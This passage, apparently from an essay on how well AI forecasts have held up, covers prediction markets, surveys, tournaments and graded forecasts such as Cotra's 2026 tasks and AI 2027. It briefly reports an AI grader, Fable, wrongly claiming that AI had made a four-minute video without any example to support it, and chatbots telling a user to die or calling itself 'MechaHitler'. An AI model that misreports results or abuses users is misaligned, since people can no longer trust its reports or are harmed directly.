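Insiders can also make the price less accurate the rest of the time by driving away other traders. Suppose Ana thinks a launch has a 30% chance and offers to sell Yes contracts at 35 cents. She expects to gain 5 cents from each buyer who knows no more than she does. If the buyer is an employee who knows that the launch will happen, she loses 65 cents. One such employee among every fourteen buyers eliminates her expected profit. She would have to raise her price or stop trading, and the market price would then reflect less of what she knows.

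Lab employees have a smaller advantage on five-year questions about AI. They may know what the next model can do, but nobody in 2026 knows whether a model will write a great novel in 2031. They may still know much more than outsiders about what their company plans to attempt. An employee who learned that a team was about to run the four tests for weakly general AI would have a large advantage over an outsider who understood the technology equally well.

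When a task is hard to test, the most valuable inside information may be the resolver's opinion. An editor on a judging panel who has read the AI's manuscript knows how she will vote before any trader does, and she could bet through a friend. UMA voters who trade on disputes they help decide already have this kind of advantage and can use it openly.

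## Surveys and tournaments checked against outcomes

Organizers of surveys and forecasting tournaments ask a known group the same questions and keep every answer, so they can later compare experts with amateurs, or people who expected rapid progress with people who didn't. A market price, by contrast, shows little about who the traders were or why they disagreed. Several groups' first forecasts about AI have now come due, mostly one to three years after they were made.

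### A record set on the due date

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their first forecasts with the results.

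| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing pictures altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The MATH record was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they expected it to pass 50% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress, but the record passed 50% three years earlier than they had forecast.

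The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted. If they had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit had kept the MMLU result outside his 90% interval, but he was fairly sure he would have missed on MATH anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. The group used a tool without the limit, but the MATH score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for the 2026 record.

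People who had seen Minerva's score did much better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews forecasts that Steinhardt and others made in the summer of 2022. By June 2023 the record scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. He thought the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. But Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published advances would already give 74.2%.

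Even the 69.6% score depended on the rules. The paper that reported it also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data the rules didn't allow. A few weeks later, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Commenters disagreed about whether such a score could count in later years, since running code is a lot like using a calculator. One pointed to a comment from early 2022 that ruled out calculators, but that comment was posted on a different Metaculus question.

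### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger comparison from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics to exchange arguments with "superforecasters". Williams, in a summary written with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, according to a later institute paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

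When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the accuracy of forecasters in a tournament on existential risk, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
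|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The superforecasters may have known less about recent results. In their first round of forecasts for MATH, due around the time Minerva scored 50.3%, they put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their not anticipating Minerva, though some may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts in the final round.

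The experts weren't better at forecasting in general. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

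The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have failed completely on MATH, so this result is little help in deciding how to forecast AI.

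The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the other forecasters about threats to humanity, especially AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk a person expected, so it gave outsiders little help in choosing between the groups.

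The next large set of questions is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. It is clear who resolves the question, but the answer depends on what Bostrom counts as AGI and whether he comments.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey of AI forecasts for 2025 from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains the questions, and Epoch AI analyzed the answers after the year ended.

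This was far from a random sample, even of people who work on AI. Almost three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would be extremely bad for humanity.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
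|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
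| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts that were mostly too low with forecasts that were mostly too high. In December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. If more people had answered in January, the overall median would have been further from the result.

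On Cybench, some respondents thought the tasks would stay difficult. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because that would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave respondents an outdated record of 35% as a starting point, when the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with another model.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasonably argued that progress would be fast because many companies train their models to do well on this benchmark, but the record stopped at about 81%.

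People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other forecasters did, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Epoch AI points out that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away. A year of benchmark results could not settle that disagreement.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about a third did so for each question. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average across all seven questions was about 77%, which is close to 80% but only weak evidence of good calibration. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the average rests on seven events and would be very different if two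 or three had gone another way.

#### What the organizers had to decide

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecast gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system and dropped one of the areas, persuasion, so nobody could resolve the question.

The new system still covered biological and chemical weapons, but differently. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected this question to resolve as "ambiguous". Epoch AI's later table lists it as Yes, because a newer model seemed to meet the original definition of high risk. The median forecasts were 60% and 65% for the other two increases, both of which happened, and 30% for this one. The medians' average Brier score is 0.14 if this question is left out, but counting it as Yes raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25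 for answering 50% every time.

The revenue question had a different problem, which was that its starting figure was too low. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting point gives about $22 billion, so the old figure may explain around 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from the companies growing faster than forecast, as their combined revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

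For RE-Bench, forecasters were asked to predict the best score on the original seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from testing one model on only five of them. If that model had scored 0.5 on each of the other two, its average would have been 0.95, and the forecast of 1.1 would have been too high instead of slightly too low. Untested models might have scored better. Some forecasters seem to have paid little attention to the scale, because they predicted averages above 1.82, the highest score thought possible.

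Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The computer science students who provided the human comparison had scored 72.4%, so the correction would have changed the answer to a question on whether AI would match them by the end of 2025 from No to Yes. However, the benchmark's tasks had also changed since the students took it.

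The question about public concern had clear criteria, because the polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. But someone who is afraid of losing her job to AI might answer "unemployment", so concern about AI could have grown more than the result suggests. The forecasters could have been partly right about public concern even though they got the poll result wrong. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new survey that again includes questions about revenue and public opinion.

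### Surveys about human-level AI

The best-known surveys of researchers ask about events that are mostly still in the future. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when tasks such as writing a bestseller would become feasible. Grace and colleagues reported the results.

The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. When the researchers were asked instead when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

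The way the survey asks for a probability also affects the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. AI Impacts has consistently found that asking for the probability leads to later forecasts than asking for the year.

None of these forecasts can be checked yet. The researchers gave only a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. They also predicted that some smaller achievements would be feasible within the next few years, including songs that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work, but no resolver can observe feasibility.

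The Forecasting Research Institute started a more regular survey in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Among those who assumed this would happen by 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

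The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Combining the two answers gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Survey | What machines have to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Any occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
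| AI Digest, winter 2024–25 | Every cognitive task, better and more cheaply than workers | about 2030 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Digest date is by far the earliest, possibly because the survey's question left out physical work, because its respondents followed a website about rapid AI progress, or both. Epoch AI describes the survey's definition as covering "every task", which seems to include robotics, but the question printed by Binksmith and colleagues specifies cognitive tasks.

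The institute changed its report of one early result after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected. It had described several scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The report then presented the predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. The commenter pointed out that forecasting 55% of the vote for a candidate doesn't mean giving her a 55% chance of winning. If the forecaster is confident of the 55%, her chance of winning may be close to 100%.

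Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, on the survey of late 2025, finds that AI had exceeded most panelists' near-term forecasts on benchmarks, including difficult coding tasks. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panelists also raised their estimates of AI's effect on the world by 2040.

### What happens to accuracy after five years

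Few forecasters have made precise predictions about the distant future that were later checked. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzes forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

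The study covered things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, so a forecaster can do quite well by expecting most countries to stay as they are. AI records, by contrast, have changed every few months. The study gives some hope that specialist knowledge can help over long periods, but it can't be used to estimate how accurate a five-year forecast of AI will be.

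Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old predictions for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, and found that many are too imprecise to score, which limits their use as evidence. One of his examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion. Because the forecast had no stated margin of error, it is unclear whether that was close enough to count as correct.

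Muehlhauser also warns that whoever measures something when people forecast it may no longer measure it reliably when the forecast is due. This happened with OpenAI's ratings within five months. A five-year question that relied on a company's own categories would face the same risk for about twelve times as long.

Steinhardt's contest provides a little direct evidence about AI. Its forecasters predicted four years ahead, and within the first year the record score on MATH almost reached their forecast for 2025. The 2022 tournament should provide more evidence in 2030, when the institute can test whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight.

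### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Forecasters who won't learn the answer for decades have little reason to work hard on their forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. The organizer divides people with strong records into two separate groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The organizer can calculate that median as soon as everyone has answered.

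Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

People rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. Forecasters have no reason to give a careless answer if they know that at least one of the others always does the modeling, and if they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

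The paper also gives a mathematical version. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. If *A* is her own best estimate and *B* is what she expects the others to say on average, her best forecast is

f = (αA + πB) / (α + π)

In the model, each person's information is independent and unbiased, so *B* equals *A* and she reports what she believes. If she thinks the others are biased, the reward gives her a reason to misreport. For example, if the weights are equal and she thinks the others are 20 points too low, she should report 10 points below her own estimate. A larger prize would move her report even closer to theirs.

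Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share such a bias. But superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold as early as one did. An expert who thought the chance was 20% but wanted only to match the superforecasters would have been rewarded for writing about 2%.

Private information causes a similar problem, because a fact that the other group hasn't found won't affect its median. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they learn. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. The organizer can keep the teams anonymous to prevent friends in different groups from agreeing on an answer.

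#### The experiment

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They asked 1,284 people from the website Prolific to forecast ten quantities for June 30, about four weeks away, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another could win the same prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group took part in a lottery.

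| Group | Median error (lower is better) | Median error using full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are relative to the control group's average, so they can be negative. Both kinds of reward improved accuracy. The two rewarded groups' central estimates were about equally good, but the group paid for matching the panel did slightly worse when the researchers scored the full ranges. Both groups spent about as long on the survey.

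This shows that people can make good forecasts while trying to predict experts. But the experts in the experiment were also competing to be accurate, and everyone knew the real numbers would arrive within weeks. On a question that nobody can resolve, the panel would have no such incentive, and each group would be predicting people who were trying to predict them. The experiment didn't test whether forecasts would still be accurate under those conditions.

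In a second study, which came closer to the real use, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations still look sensible in hindsight. But the method rewards forecasters for converging, so agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends the method for long-range questions but says the gains in information may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

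### Which way the forecasts were wrong

The errors differ by type of question.

| Type of question | Results compared with forecasts |
|---|---|
| Language and mathematics, forecast in 2021 and 2022 | Higher on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad |
| Benchmarks for 2025 | Higher on four of five, two of them only just |
| Image and video recognition, forecast in 2021 | One higher, one lower |
| AI companies' revenue | Much higher |
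| Public concern about technology | Lower |
| Climate technology | Less progress on both examples: hydrogen cost more, and machines removed less carbon dioxide |

The forecasts of AI performance covered eleven different tests, and nine results were higher than forecast. If each result had been equally likely to fall above or below its forecast, nine or more would have been higher only about 3% of the time. But the forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were nearly exact, and the RE-Bench score came from an incomplete test. Without those two, seven of nine results were higher, and seven or more would be higher by chance about 9% of the time.

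Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat the tests as independent when a single new model can break several records at once. Having 421 respondents doesn't fix this, since they all forecast the same few events. The errors on MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's contest and in the 2022 tournament also partly reflect the same surprise.

Forecasters sometimes overestimated progress too. Those who had seen Minerva's result slightly overestimated the next year's progress on MATH, and those who had seen o3's result overestimated progress on FrontierMath. An earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters there had expected too much progress. The safest conclusion is that forecasters tended to underestimate language models between 2021 and 2025, especially just before a large jump in performance.

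There is much less evidence about AI's effects outside benchmarks. The claim that forecasters underestimate revenue and overestimate public concern is based on one question about each, both from the same year's survey. None of the resolved questions were about whether an AI could write a good novel or organize a wedding, so a forecaster who raises her estimates for those tasks because others' forecasts for MATH were too low is assuming that their forecasts for those tasks are too low as well.

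## Published forecasts graded one by one

Survey organizers tend to ask about benchmarks, revenue and dates because they need questions that hundreds of people can answer. But a single author can forecast almost anything, including children's parties, short films and the tone of political argument. The same author often decides afterwards whether the forecast came true, and on topics like these that decision can matter as much as the forecast.

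### Ten tasks for 2026

In mid-January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts, covering an easier and a harder task in each of five kinds of work. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by December 31, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She graded the forecasts early, on August 13, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Work | Chance | Task | Verdict in August |
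|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 80% | Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done |
| Playing games | 20% | Win as often as a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game | Not yet |
| Logistics | 80% | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear |
| Logistics | 20% | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | 80% | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video with a plot and at least two characters | Not yet, but close |
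| Video | 20% | Make a film of over ten minutes that she can't easily tell from a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | 80% | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that people buy | Probably done |
| Game design | 20% | Make a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel that matches or beats a game she named | Clearly not done |
| Mathematics | 80% | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done |
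| Mathematics | 20% | Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish | Unclear, but done "in spirit" |

The Olympiad forecast was easy to grade because several AI systems got perfect scores in July. The *Pokémon* forecast took more judgment. One Claude model finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and a newer one, Fable, took about 50 hours to finish *Pokémon FireRed* in June. Cotra thinks a ten-year-old might not be much faster. She adds that the model used far less computation than a child's brain, which she considers the fairest comparison, although her January forecast didn't mention computation.

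She also thinks she set the two video tasks too close together. Anything that can make the longer film can presumably make the short video, so her odds of 80% for the short video and 20% for the film implied that an AI success on the first would leave a 25% chance of success on the second. By August she suspected that most of the difficulty lay in making four coherent minutes, which would make 25% too low.

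Fable and OpenAI's Sol did much of the grading. Fable's first answer was that AI had already made the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked the models for their best examples, they returned only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. If she had accepted the first answer, she would have recorded a success without an example to support it.

#### The party nobody has seen

Cotra thinks AI agents have every skill the birthday party requires, from finding a date to ordering the piñata, but she knows of no case in which one did the whole job. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone reporting it, and Sol thought it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but called the result unclear, because an agent might succeed if someone put more effort into setting it up and spent more than they would want to on a child's party.

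Her January rules partly address this doubt. In the original post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that if a task was hard to test directly, she would rely on friends who understand current AI. If budget mattered, the AI could spend about as much as a person would charge for the same job. An agent that cost as much as a professional party planner would therefore count, even if few parents would pay for it.

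The lack of a known example is better evidence about the wedding than about the birthday party. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to offer AI wedding planning, and Cotra is sure she would have heard about the first wedding that an AI organized from start to finish. A parent whose AI organized a birthday party has much less reason to publicize it.

#### Proofs without a paper

In the months before Cotra's review, AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and software verified them. She announced on X that AI had reached the milestone in her forecast about the mathematics paper. Several people replied that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra agreed that this made the result ambiguous, and that agents might still not have written such a paper by the end of the year. But she felt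 that AI had reached the milestone in spirit, because in January she had been thinking mostly about the mathematics.

Her wording was "write a paper", so a strict grader would require an agent to write one, while a lenient grader would say the writing was never the interesting part. Submitting an agent's unedited paper to a journal would test the strict version, but journals can take a year or more to decide.

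#### What the unclear cases do to the score

Counting the mathematics paper as done raises Cotra's Brier score for that forecast from 0.04 to 0.64, and her average over ten forecasts by 0.06. Counting the party as done lowers her average by the same amount, because she gave it 80%. The table shows her average if the visual novel counts as done and nothing else changes by December 31.

| Party | Paper | Tasks done | Average Brier score |
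|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Not done | 4 | 0.10 |
| Done | Done | 5 | 0.16 |
| Not done | Not done | 3 | 0.16 |
| Not done | Done | 4 | 0.22 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used only 80% and 20% would expect to score 0.16. Cotra did clearly better than that, clearly worse, or exactly as well, depending on two judgment calls. The visual novel is also disputable, because the people who sell AI-made games probably did more than write a one-paragraph prompt. If it doesn't count either, her worst score rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

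The two unclear tasks also affect the estimate of how fast AI progressed compared with her forecasts. She expected AI to manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and 60% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August, so a steady pace would have produced three by then. Progress was on schedule if neither unclear task counts, and far ahead if both do. Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, which fits best if one of the two counts.

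She was careful about applying this to bigger questions, such as her 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are also easier for AI. Her 2025 record is another reason for caution, because she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast that year. But lowering her 2026 mathematics forecasts to correct for that would have made them worse.

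### A five-year forecast told as a story

Cotra's forecasts covered less than a year. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as if it had already happened. In his version of 2022, people pay for chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow.

Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for these details, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. He also didn't expect all of them to come true. If a story contains 35 independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.04%. A reader therefore has to judge the forecast by how many details came true and how surprising those were in 2021.

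*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) attempts this for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of details that were fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader also rated how hard each prediction was, from common knowledge to things that no trend suggested. One of the most impressive predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. Claims about technology seemed more accurate than those about society.

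The grader spent about an hour on all 35 predictions and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so the grading wasn't fully independent.

Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 computing operations. The grader listed this among his best predictions, but had compared it with a model that used less than a tenth of that amount. After a reader suggested a different model, which used 3 × 10^25, the grader switched to it. When a forecast says "something like" a number and gives no margin of error, a grader can call it accurate even if the figure used to check it changes tenfold.

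#### The last two years of the story

The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 come closest to a real five-year test, but their main assessment so far is a conversation with their author, Kokotajlo. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and called it frighteningly accurate. Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer, in teams that check each other's work. He called these teams "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble today's AI agents. He had also written that the age of the AI assistant would arrive in 2026.

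He expected companies to develop the agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He also thought AI assistants would play video games with their users, and now says he should have worked out how little money that would make. New chip factories took longer than he expected, so the chip shortage didn't ease in 2024.

People who agree on what happened can still grade a forecast differently. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. Collier counts this forecast in Kokotajlo's favor because he saw the conflict coming. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes of Kokotajlo's whole essay, "He got it all right", then lists the chip restrictions among the exceptions because the date was wrong.

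Propaganda is the hardest part of Kokotajlo's forecast to grade. He predicted that AI would make persuasion and censorship so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use largely separate online services. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this. But he also said that the effect of AI propaganda might be as large as he had predicted and still go unnoticed, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Later he said he was probably just wrong.

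The propaganda Kokotajlo predicted and Cotra's birthday party might both have happened without anyone noticing. A parent with a modest budget could test the party forecast, but measuring how much bots have changed political opinion would be a major research project. Kokotajlo's further prediction that people would visibly divide into separate services is easier to check. Some did move to sites such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but he acknowledged that plenty of left-wing users had stayed on X.

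### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, another year-by-year story. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superhuman by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real AI progress with the pace in the story. A score of 100% means progress is on schedule, and 50% means it is half as fast.

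AI 2027 forecast that the leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as forecast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI 2027 also forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

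The team's overall figure was about 65%, but it depended on how they averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team got 75% or 84% when they weighted all 15 equally, depending on whether they used the mean or the median, and between 58% and 66% when they weighted each category equally. They preferred to weight by category because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than other measures.

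This choice matters because the team uses the pace to adjust its dates. The events that AI 2027 places in January 2027 would happen around May 2027 at a pace of 84%, or around April 2028 at 58%. Both calculations assume that the rest of the story will unfold as written, only more slowly. The graded part provides little evidence for that assumption because it covers just the first nine months, before the most extraordinary events.

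#### Which forecast to grade

METR, a research organization, estimates how long a programming task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The team's published graph of this measure contained an error, so the team had to decide what counted as its prediction. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph forecast, but 104% as fast as the team's model should have shown. The second figure is a better test of the model, but many readers had seen only the graph.

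The team also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research. The speed-up looked far behind schedule, but one of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the team had later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and less because growth had been slow since then. No outside measurement could settle the matter, so the team was comparing its old estimate with a new one.

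The team judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be on track. Some of these were easy to get right, and the team says one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they wrote it. Others were vague. The story said there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to behavior that users didn't encourage, and users were only partly responsible for Grok's behavior, so the team judged the result unclear.

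A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected more broadly that forecasts about benchmarks and revenue can be checked against numbers, but no one can grade a claim that a model reliably shares its developer's goals until something goes badly wrong.

#### Outside checks on AI agents

Outsiders who graded AI 2027's forecasts about AI agents disagreed. The story had predicted a score of about 65% in August 2025 on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, but by then a revised version of the benchmark had replaced the original. *Checking in on AI-2027* uses the revised version, on which a Claude model scored 62% in late September, and calls the forecast remarkably accurate. But when researchers ran older models on both versions, one scored eight points higher on the revised version and another scored seven points lower. The three-point gap between the forecast and the result is too small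 to interpret, because switching versions can change a score by more than twice that much.

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* takes the less favorable view in its title. A commenter argued that OSWorld has serious grading problems because it tests AI on websites that change while its answer key stays the same. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team's median dates were by then between 2028 and 2033, so readers who treat the scenario as a firm prediction of superhuman AI in 2027 are grading an outcome the team no longer considers the most likely.

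#### From 65% to 75%

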